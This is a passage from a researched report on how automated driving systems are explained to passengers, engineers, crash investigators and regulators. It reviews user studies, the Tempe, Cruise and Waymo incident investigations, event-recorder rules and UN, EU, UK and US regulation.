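| Detailed, 1 error in 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.64 |
| Detailed, 12 errors in 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.90 |

When half the explanations were wrong, passengers were significantly more anxious than on either of the other rides. They also felt significantly less safe than on the detailed ride with one error. Vague explanations did not make people feel safer than detailed ones with few errors, so the researchers found little support for their idea that passengers would be happier with less detail.

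One participant said that general terms such as "road user" made it feel as if the vehicle understood its surroundings better, because the explanation was correct. This can lead to over-trust, which means relying on a system more than its performance justifies, because the vague wording made the car seem more competent without improving its perception. Engineers need the specific label, even when it is wrong, because seeing a pedestrian labelled "cyclist" could lead them to a fault in the detector.

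The experiment measured how passengers felt, not how well they understood the car. They could press a button whenever the car's decision or explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe, and they pressed it most often on the ride with the most errors. But passengers could have pressed it because of the driving as well as because of a wrong explanation, so the number of presses doesn't show how many errors they noticed.

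In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), participants watched driving videos with three kinds of explanation. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, one kind gave the right action and the right reason, another gave the right action but said the car braked for a cyclist, and the third got both wrong. The study examined comfort, reliance, satisfaction and driving confidence. It could be adapted to test fault-finding by also asking people which explanations were wrong and how. That test would cover only errors that people can see for themselves, and would miss plausible reasons that had no influence on the driving.

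More trust is not always better. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) treats it as surprising that explanations had not consistently raised trust in earlier studies, but this would be a good result if the cars were unreliable. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues warn that high trust can reduce a driver's attention, and that inactivity can make it harder to take over safely. They also describe a study by Ayoub and colleagues in which drivers quickly adjusted their trust when the car clearly demonstrated its limitations. Showing people where a system fails may therefore help them trust it appropriately more than explaining its successes does, at least for drivers who can act on the information.

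### Showing how sure the car is

According to *When2Talk* (2026), earlier research suggests that communicating uncertainty can help people judge more accurately what an automated car can do. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues summarise two 2019 experiments by Kunze and colleagues. In one, a heartbeat animation showing several levels of uncertainty helped operators adjust their trust in the automation and improved their situation awareness. In the other, an uncertainty display in the operator's peripheral vision reduced workload and improved takeovers. The takeover result is the stronger evidence that such a display is useful, because researchers can observe how well someone takes control.

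An animation may be enough to tell a driver to get ready, but it would not help an engineer work out why the car held its speed beside the van. For that, the engineer needs a probability, such as a pedestrian score of 0.02 from the detector for the patch, and each way of presenting it leaves something out.

As a percentage, the score becomes "2% pedestrian". A hurried reader could mistake this for the chance that someone will step into the road. That chance is 0.4% in the earlier example, because a pedestrian, if present, steps out only one time in five. The label would have to state which event the percentage refers to.

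A frequency such as "20 of 1,000 patches like this one were pedestrians" makes the event clearer. It also prompts an engineer to ask which 1,000 patches, and whether the team recorded them in similar light. But it looks like the result of a count even if software only converted an unchecked score into this form, and such a number could be badly wrong. In the earlier example of poor calibration, the true count for such a score was 100 in 1,000.

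Colours are quick to read but hide differences within each band. If a display stays green for scores up to 0.20, it is green at both 0.02 and 0.10, although the planner in the van example keeps the car at the same speed for the first score and slows it for the second. To reflect that decision, the colour would have to change at the score where the planner starts to slow the car, and that score moves whenever someone changes a penalty.

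Phrases such as "possible pedestrian" are as vague as "may" was in the driving models' explanations, and different readers may take them to mean different probabilities. An engineer could use the phrase, the number and the calibration record together, but a driver has much less time to interpret them.

These examples come from the arithmetic of the van scene and show what each format omits. Only an experiment could establish which format leads drivers or engineers to better decisions.

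### Engineers using explanation tools

Technical training doesn't reliably protect people from misreading explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that data scientists misread and placed too much trust in the output of tools meant to make machine-learning models understandable. Those tools were not specific to driving, but engineers who use attribution maps could easily make the same mistakes. For example, an engineer could take a bright patch at the van's edge as confirmation of a fault they already suspect.

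Researchers could test explanations of driving software directly by planting a different fault in each of three copies. In one copy, the detector could score half-hidden pedestrians too low. In another, the prediction module could leave out paths into the road, and in the third, the planner could give too little weight to a collision. All three faults might produce the same failure to slow beside the van. Some engineers would investigate with an explanation tool and others with the ordinary logs alone. The researchers would record whether each engineer blamed the right module, how long it took and how confident the engineer was.

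Such a study should also give some engineers a misleading explanation, because a tool that makes people faster and more confident but no more accurate could do harm.

Recruiting enough specialists may be difficult. Suppose engineers find the right module half the time without the tool and three-quarters of the time with it. If each engineer investigates one fault, the study would need about 58 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The nine Motional experts in one of the CW-Net studies would be far too few. Giving each engineer several faults would reduce the number of engineers needed, provided that solving one fault didn't reveal the answer to the next.

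### Why results from passengers do not carry over to regulators

None of the experiments described here tested crash investigators or type-approval assessors, who check whether a type of vehicle meets the requirements for sale. Omeiza's questions about who had broken a traffic rule come closest to an investigator's work. The "why not" group did significantly better on them than every other group, but the average across all groups was only 5.3 out of 10. The participants were also members of the public looking at complete drawings of simple scenes, while an investigator may have to work with damaged sensors, missing records and witnesses who disagree.

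A table of probabilities for every nearby object would overwhelm a passenger, who has only a few seconds to take in an explanation, but an assessor can spend days on it and compare it with design documents, test results and software logs. Evidence that an explanation overloads drivers is therefore no reason to withhold it from assessors.

In other ways, the assessor's task is harder. The passengers in the simulator could look at the road and see that the "cyclist" was a pedestrian. An assessor who reads a company's report can make that comparison only if the company also supplies the sensor recordings. The company may also choose which cases to include, and a few clear explanations of successful stops can give a false impression of the whole system.

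An assessor also has to consider the whole fleet. In the simulator, passengers felt about as safe when one explanation in 22 was wrong as they did when the explanations were vague. If a fleet generated a million explanations with the same error rate, about 45,000 would be wrong. An assessor would need to know whether those errors were scattered among harmless cases, such as vans mistaken for buses, or concentrated in cases involving half-hidden children. An assessor can't learn that from passengers' comfort or their ability to predict the next stop.

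Researchers could test explanations with assessors by preparing files on two automated driving systems, one with a known defect, such as missing pedestrians at dusk. Some assessors would receive only the usual test results, and others would also receive explanations. Researchers would measure how often each group rejected the defective system and how often it approved the sound one. They would need both measures because explanations that simply made assessors more willing to approve both systems would make the roads less safe.

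## What has explained real crashes?

The experiments with passengers and drivers did not include crash investigators, who have had to explain real failures and whose reports describe the evidence they used. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is one of the most detailed public accounts. The NTSB is a US agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. Its report covers the crash on the night of 18 March 2018 in which an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona.

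### Tempe, 2018

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h) with a test operator behind the wheel. Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. From then on, the log records how the perception system classified her and what path the software predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
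|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the SUV's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

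The design rules, rather than the log, explain why the software kept predicting that a woman walking across the road would stay where she was. To predict an object's path, the software combined the object's usual goal with its tracking history, the record of where it had been. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using that history. An object classified as "other" had no goal either, so the software treated it as stationary. Vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane were generally assigned the goal of following that lane. The sensors had recorded a series of the woman's positions as she crossed the road, but the software stopped using the earlier ones each time it reclassified her.

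The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's speed, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the car needed to brake harder than 7 m/s² or increase its braking faster than a set limit, which Uber defined as an emergency. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake at its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking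 could no longer prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The SUV was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

The recorded speeds imply that the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Stopping from 43 mph at the limit of 7 m/s² takes about 27 metres, so immediate braking at that rate would not have prevented the collision. It would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph if the brakes had reached full force at once, but the software limited how fast braking could increase, so the reduction would have been smaller. The delay therefore made the collision more severe, but most of the chance to avoid it had already been lost in the previous 4.4 seconds, when the software kept discarding the pedestrian's tracking history.

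The software's failure is only part of the NTSB's explanation. The NTSB gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her, and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with that braking active, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

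Uber supplied the data on what the software had detected and planned, along with a playback of the sensor recordings. Investigators could check the SUV's recorded movements against data from the Volvo's standard control modules, and the two agreed, but the modules did not record classifications or predicted paths. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists three members of the group that examined the software: an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a Volvo adviser. Such a group has ready access to people who know the design, but it also relies on the company under investigation to describe that design accurately.

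Outside records were also decisive in checking the operator's account. She said she had been attending to the test system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction near that time, and a streaming provider's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip.

NTSB's timeline gives no class scores and doesn't explain why the lidar data led to "vehicle" at one moment and "other" at the next. Uber could repair the software without knowing why, by keeping an object's history when its classification changed. According to Fortune (2019), the company told NTSB that the revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is Uber's assessment of its own repair, but it fits the diagnosis. The classifier's errors did so much damage because the original software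 discarded an object's history at each change, under a rule that people had written and could read.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped briefly, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise (2024) released two reviews it had commissioned, one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the technical causes and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators.

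Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and that their predicted paths were consistent with a collision between them. The planner checked whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, but not what might happen if they hit each other. The Nissan struck the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. That was the last moment when a braking command could have prevented contact. The command came 0.25 seconds before contact and reduced the speed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Exponent judged that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

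However, a human driver would not have driven on. After the impact, the collision software used tracking data from just before contact to work out which side of the car had been hit. The pedestrian was lying on the road, and the lidar sensors that served this software could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. It therefore ordered a stop in the outermost lane, to get the car away from traffic, instead of the emergency stop it would have ordered for a frontal impact. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but an error in its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position. The car moved off again 1.83 seconds after the impact and reached 7.7 mph.

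The video could easily mislead a viewer about why the car drove on and why it finally stopped. The car stopped correctly classifying the woman as a person about 0.3 seconds before contact, but Exponent ruled this out as a cause of the dragging because the collision software treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as it would a pedestrian. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others and the software responded as it would to a fault in the vehicle, not because it detected the woman underneath.

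Exponent based these findings on a frame-by-frame review of the car's data in Cruise's own viewing software, design documents, interviews with Cruise's engineers and Cruise's internal analysis of the causes. It warned that it couldn't guarantee that the material from Cruise was accurate or complete, and that it had no time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Cruise redacted many technical passages in the public version as confidential business information, including much of the account of how the software interpreted the impact. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, based an academic analysis of the crash on this redacted version, so agreement between his analysis and Exponent's would not independently confirm the data.

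### What Cruise left out

At 3:45 a.m. on the night of the crash, a Cruise engineer told colleagues he had worked out from remote-assistance data that the car had moved after the impact. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators later that day. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video without explaining it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October.

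The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead regulators. It had not interviewed any regulators, and Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine (Claims Journal, 2024). The report went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). This admission seriously weakens Quinn Emanuel's conclusion.

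NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty on 30 September 2024 for the incomplete crash report (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). NHTSA's consent order also records that Cruise amended four earlier reports to add necessary details about the driving system's role or performance. Regulators can't use a company's internal logs, however good, if they don't know what to ask for.

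### Austin and Santa Monica, 2026

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the robotaxi sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

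A person's mistake partly explains this case, and no analysis of a neural network would have revealed it. The account doesn't explain why the software needed to ask, or why one wrong answer was enough to make it pass a bus whose stop arms were still out. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) says that other vehicles passing the bus prompted the question. That is plausible, but NTSB gives only the order of events and doesn't say one caused the other.

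The public record is clearer about the repair than about the fault. Waymo notified NHTSA on 10 December 2025 of a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. By then, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star. NTSB's account doesn't identify the fault that the update was meant to correct. It gives the generation of the driving system but not the software version, so it's unclear whether the robotaxi in the January incident already had the update. The incident could be evidence that the repair was incomplete only if the robotaxi had the update, and even then the failure might have had a different cause.

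Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case of a Waymo vehicle passing a school bus, on 25 March. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, judges that the recall did not fully solve the problem and expects a final NTSB report to take 12 to 24 months. NHTSA is also investigating, partly to find out how Waymo designed the system to comply with school bus laws, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*. As in Tempe, design documents may explain as much as logs do.

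Another Waymo case from 2026 closely resembles the parked-van example. The Santa Monica Daily Press reports the NTSB's preliminary findings on a robotaxi that hit a student near a school. The student got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead. The robotaxi was coming the other way at 17 mph when it braked, but it still struck her. Video from a school camera and the robotaxi shows how she came to be in the road. To explain the robotaxi's speed, investigators would also need to know when it first detected her and whether its planner had allowed for people hidden by the queue.

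### What recorders have to keep

Uber and Cruise had detailed logs because they were developing the software. The recorders specified in vehicle regulations store far less data. An event data recorder (EDR) in an ordinary car saves a few seconds of data around a crash. US rules don't require cars to have an EDR, but they specify what an installed EDR must save, including speed, throttle, braking, seat-belt use and airbag deployment. The rules long required five seconds of pre-crash driving data, and a 2024 amendment extends that to 20 seconds.

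Such recorders also need a trigger. In the Tempe SUV, one module's threshold for a sudden-deceleration event was a loss of 7 mph within a second. The SUV slowed by only about 2 mph in the 0.7 seconds after it hit Herzberg. In Austin there was no collision, so a crash-triggered recorder would not have saved any data.

The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) is mainly meant to show whether a person or the system was driving. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, a level 3 function, requires one. The DSSAD must record the time of events such as switching the system on or off, a request for the driver to take over, and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. The software version at each event must also be identifiable, which the US recorder rules do not require. Neither set of rules requires a record of confidence scores, predicted paths or rejected trajectories.

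In Tempe, a DSSAD would have shown that the system was active until the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. An EDR, if triggered, would have shown the car slowing from about 44 mph to 39. Both records would also be consistent with sensors that never detected Herzberg, and an engineer who believed that explanation might have replaced the sensors and left the tracking rule unchanged.

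The missing data would have answered questions that Uber's published timeline leaves open. The scores for "vehicle" and "other" could show why the label switched between them. Almost equal scores would mean that small amounts of noise could have caused the switches, while swings from near 0 to near 1 would mean that the input or the network's response to it had changed sharply. A record of rejected trajectories could show whether the planner evaluated braking 1.5 seconds before impact and why it chose steering. Engineers also need the exact model version to be sure that a rerun of the recorded scene reproduces the original decision.

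### If one network had been driving

The Tempe timeline has columns for classification and predicted path because Uber's modules passed those quantities to one another. An end-to-end model without readable intermediate outputs could have produced the same dangerous trajectory, but its log might have contained only sensor data, planned trajectories and the car's movements. Investigators could have established that the planned path led into Herzberg, but not whether the network had failed to detect her or had predicted that she would stop. Even if training had produced a similar weakness, they would have found no written rule about tracking history.

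With the sensor recordings, the exact model and any information it carried over from earlier moments, they could still have rerun the scene without the bicycle, or with Herzberg on a crosswalk, to see whether the plan changed. This counterfactual testing would have the same problem of making realistic edits. It could show when the model fails, though several internal causes might produce the same pattern of failures.

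Both real systems had opaque parts. Exponent describes Cruise's prediction module as an end-to-end deep-learning model. Investigators could see from the logged paths that the module predicted the pedestrian would stay out of the robotaxi's lane, but they could not read the reason from its parameters. However, Uber's one-second delay and Cruise's choice between stopping manoeuvres were explicit rules. Investigators can still examine such rules if a company keeps them outside an end-to-end model.

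### Few cases, chosen by their consequences

These investigations are a small and unusual sample. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle. A second-by-second timeline of the fatal crash was made public 20 months after it happened. Explanations that worked for a few severe failures may not work for the faults that cause most minor ones, and the cases published in detail may be those where the logs happened to be clear.

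Independent evidence is also better at showing what a car did than what its software computed. The school bus in Austin had its own cameras, but any confidence score behind the robotaxi's question would be in Waymo's records. Investigators can demand such records, and false statements can lead to prosecution, as they did for Cruise. But investigators can't notice that a record is missing unless they know it exists.

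Investigators also can't tell from a crash report how often the same fault occurs without harm. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks while the system was driving. Logs from those encounters could have shown how often the software changed a pedestrian's classification and discarded the tracking history, and how often an operator or luck prevented a collision.

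## Do the rules require a self-driving system to be explained?

California's regulators could not ask Cruise about a dragging that nobody had mentioned to them. Rules can reduce that problem by setting out in advance what a company has to show. For the car approaching the parked van, they could impose any of three duties on the manufacturer:

- To explain the model's internal working, for example why the detector gave the patch behind the van a pedestrian score of 0.02.
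- To document the design and its limits, such as the conditions the system can't handle and its response to a failed sensor.
- To show safe behaviour, with test results and road data on how the car drives past parked vans.

None of the main regulatory regimes appears to require an explanation of the network itself. They require a company, in some form, to document its design and show safe behaviour, and it can do both even if none of its engineers knows why the network computes a particular score.

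| Rules | Document the design and its limits | Show safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Safety case, paragraph 7.3 | Assessment and confirmatory tests, paragraph 8.3 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Audit of the safety concept, Annex III, Part 2 | Traffic scenarios and tests, Annex III, Parts 1 and 3 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Authorisation requirements, section 5 | Self-driving test and safety principles, sections 1 and 2 |
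| US federal law | Defect reports after a fault, 49 CFR 573.6 | Self-certification, 49 U.S.C. 30115, and crash reports |

### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts a forum where governments negotiate common vehicle rules. On 24 June 2026, the forum adopted the same requirements for automated driving in two legal forms. The first, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that a manufacturer whose car passes in one country of that agreement can sell it in the others without further checks. The second, a global technical regulation (No. 26, according to the vehicle-rule tracking website GlobalAutoRegs), falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but does not require countries to accept each other's approvals.

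In early October 2026, neither No. 185 nor the global technical regulation yet bound manufacturers by itself. No. 185 was still a draft in a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months, it will be considered adopted and take effect at once, around 30 January 2027. The "roughly one month" in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* therefore can't be right for No. 185. The global technical regulation has been in the official registry since the June vote, in which the United States, China and the EU all voted in favour (UNECE, *ADS*, 2026). But each government must still write it into national law before it binds manufacturers there, and may decline to do so if it gives its reasons in writing (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026).

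According to UNECE, both texts require the manufacturer to run a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding and controlling hazards. The manufacturer must also test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor the cars after sale and report what it finds. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) gives no pass mark for any of these requirements. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told delegates that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria.

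The safety case is therefore central to the regime. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. In the van example, the top claim might be that the car can stop for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. The argument would divide this into smaller claims: the detector registers a half-hidden person early enough, the planner slows where someone could be hidden, and the brakes respond in time. Each claim needs evidence, such as miss rates on labelled recordings or track tests with a dummy. An attribution study of the detector could be part of that evidence, but so could ten thousand simulated drives past the van, which don't require anyone to look inside the network.

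Manufacturers must explain many of their own choices. According to UNECE's summary of the global technical regulation, paragraph 5.2.1.8.1 requires them to document the scope and limitations of every simulation tool they rely on, and paragraph 5.3.1.16 requires them to describe how the system responds to failures, for instance by switching to a redundant component. A draft guidance document also encourages them to explain why they chose the scenarios used to test the car's fallback response, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It warns that no single measure can show that the tests covered enough, so manufacturers should consider the driving environment, the skills tested, the types of scenario and the traffic rules together.

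UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a British proposal for the guidance, under which manufacturers would explain how they determined and applied the required level of safety, that of a "competent and careful human driver". They might compare the car with a model of a reference driver, or define good driving for each situation. An assessor would learn a lot about the company's standards from either explanation, but nothing about the detector's score for the patch.

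The closest thing to a duty to explain the network concerns collisions during testing. A clarification of paragraph 6.1.2.1 proposed by SAE International, and described by GlobalAutoRegs, would require a manufacturer to find and explain the root cause of any such collision. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer would also have to provide evidence before approval that it had dealt with the cause. How much the explanation reveals depends on how far the analysis goes. "The planner did not yield to the pedestrian" only restates the collision, whereas an assessor could learn what the company has to change from "the software discarded the pedestrian's tracking history at each reclassification", the main fault in Tempe. With an end-to-end model, a company may only be able to say that the training data contained too few such scenes, and would then have to show by retesting that adding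 more helped.

The guidance creates no new obligations, and the first assessors may have to review safety cases without it. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as its possible adoption date, about two months after No. 185 should take effect. Other countries will also rely on these assessors' judgement. Switzerland asked whether the rules on the competence of approval authorities apply to countries that merely receive approved cars, and the British delegate replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. If that authority accepts a weak argument about half-hidden pedestrians, the countries that recognise its approval will not routinely check the argument themselves.

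According to a summary by Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, the draft requires the company, after approval, to notify the authorities promptly of critical occurrences, report significant events soon afterwards and describe broader trends at intervals. These reports can reveal faults that testing missed. They help explain the system only indirectly, by showing engineers where to look, for example when cars repeatedly brake late near parked vehicles.

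### A separate track for AI

University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir, who calls the UN approach "technology neutral". Under this approach, a planner made of ranked rules and an end-to-end network face the same requirements. The draft rules did contain a statement on the use of AI, which CLEPA and OICA, the industry associations for suppliers and carmakers, proposed clarifying in *ADS* (2025). But most of the work on AI happens in a separate UNECE group, which produces reference material rather than requirements.

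The proposal that led to this group, UNECE's *AI*, said it was needed because manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, and approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing how companies had developed them. Without one, an authority can read a safety case without being able to tell whether the evidence about a network is any good.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group's catalogue of risks covers five stages in the life of an AI system, from specification to use on the road. The April 2026 version has 23 entries, including "blackbox behaviour", unrepresentative data and tests that cover too little, and lists standards that could help with each. The United Kingdom proposed adding six organisational risks, including a lack of independence between the people who develop a system and those who verify it. This last risk seems at least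 as important as the black box, since an explanation method is of little use if the team that trained the detector also decides which explanations to show.

None of this will bind anyone soon. UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the group has another year, until June 2027, to submit a formal document. At least two rounds of amendments to the two regulations are also planned, and the safety-case requirements are listed for review. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but called them the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

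### The European Union tests the whole car

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, since 2022. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) analyses them as a response to opacity. He starts from three kinds of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguished: companies keep their algorithms secret, most people cannot read code, and learned models can work in ways that even specialists cannot follow. He adds behaviour that emerges only when a system operates in an open, physical environment. For example, an engineer who understood every parameter in a car would still not know what a startled child will do when the car edges past a van.

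He finds that the regulation changes vehicle approval in three ways. It limits each system to an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds and weather conditions the company designed it for. It uses scenario tests to judge the behaviour of the whole system rather than the mechanisms of specific components. It also shifts towards tests on public roads and surveillance after sale, so testing continues after deployment.

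In a scenario test, an assessor would have a dummy emerge from behind the van and check whether the car stops in time. The result would be the same whether the detector had recognised a leg or the planner had learned to crawl past vans. This is a strength, because a plausible account of the car's reasons can't affect the result. But a car that merely crawls past vans might not slow beside a tall hedge, and the assessor wouldn't know that unless the test programme included a hedge.

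Eriksson concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainties and risks. Regulators instead keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the cars are on the market, which in his view makes the public the subjects of a continuing experiment. This is a fair description, but it would fit almost any regulatory regime. If Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are right that proving a car safe by driving it would take billions of miles, neither an approval test nor an explanation of the network could settle whether it is safe. Regulators can, however, control the size of the experiment and how quickly they learn from it. Europe looks weak on learning. ETSC's *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, an opinion piece from a road-safety group, calls for an EU agency that would collect data on automated and assisted driving, investigate serious collisions and publish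 its findings.

#### The AI Act's indirect route

The EU's AI Act contains much more on transparency, but it reaches type-approved vehicles only through other laws. Article 2(2) exempts products covered by the older safety laws listed in Section B of Annex I from almost all of the Act. Those laws include the two main vehicle regulations, 2018/858 and 2019/2144. Articles 107 and 109 amend these two regulations so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under them for AI that serves as a safety component.

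Article 13 comes closest to requiring an explanation. High-risk systems must be transparent enough for their deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", any ability of the system to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 13 does not apply directly to cars, so a carmaker can't breach it by selling one with an unexplained planner. The Commission would have to consider the article if it revised Regulation 2022/1426, which is based on one of the amended laws, but it could decide that documentation and tests already serve the purpose.

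The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions (Article 86) doesn't help an injured pedestrian either. It covers listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Article 2(2) also excludes type-approved vehicles from it.

### The United Kingdom punishes false information

Under section 1 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally before ministers can authorise it as self-driving. Section 2 requires ministers to publish safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Both sections concern what the vehicle does on the road. The company legally responsible for the driving must also meet requirements that ministers set in regulations, which can include duties to collect and share information.

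Section 24 makes it an offence for such a company to withhold safety information or to give safety information that is false or misleading, and section 25 increases the penalty if someone is killed or seriously injured. These sections target conduct like Cruise's silence about the dragging. The sections don't require a company to find out why its network produced a score, and a company that truthfully says it doesn't know isn't withholding information.

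How much explanation British regulators will expect depends largely on secondary regulations, which ministers have yet to complete, and on the final safety principles. In June 2025 the government said it would allow commercial pilot schemes from spring 2026 and aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

### The United States asks mostly afterwards

US federal law has no approval stage at which anyone would read an explanation of a self-driving system. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA steps in later through investigations and recalls. Those standards date from when vehicles had human drivers. In a notice about its research, NHTSA describes a project that reviewed 81 of them to determine how they apply to innovative designs, particularly vehicles with automated driving systems.

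NHTSA learns about problems partly through its Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires companies to report certain crashes. It has asked for approval to continue collecting this data for three more years, with reporting requirements that it says are lighter and more focused on safety-critical information. Consumer Reports wants the reports to also state whether the system was outside its design domain, whether a relevant part had failed, whether the system had asked someone to take over or started a fallback manoeuvre, and whether a remote assistant was involved. It also wants companies to report miles driven, because crash counts mean little without that figure.

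These additions would make the reports far more useful, but the reports would still describe the circumstances of a crash without explaining the planner's decisions. An order limited to crashes would also exclude the Austin incident, in which the robotaxi passed a school bus without hitting anyone.

US law requires a kind of explanation once a company admits a fault. Under 49 CFR 573.6, a recall report must describe the defect, the events that led the company to identify it, and the remedy. The company can describe the defect as a behaviour, such as "the vehicle may pass a stopped school bus", without identifying what in the software caused it. If NHTSA wants more, it can demand records and answers to specific questions under 49 U.S.C. 30166.

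The global technical regulation would change US practice more than European practice, because it would require companies to write a safety case before deployment. The United States has no approval authority, so someone else would have to check the safety case. Consumer Reports fears that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" and wants NHTSA or outside experts to assess them independently. The United States voted for the regulation in June, but the vote only obliges the government to consider adopting it.

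### What the technical standards add

A safety case needs criteria for good evidence about a neural network. Companies mostly take these from voluntary standards, four of which are relevant to explanation.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, lists the topics that a safety case for an autonomous product should address, but doesn't prescribe a design or a pass mark. A company that leaves out a topic has to justify the omission. The standard, whose principal author was Koopman, who later analysed the Cruise crash, includes a section on machine learning and calls for an independent assessor to check the safety case. For the detector by the van, the company would have to argue that its training data represent the streets where the car will drive, and that the detector copes with objects it has rarely seen.

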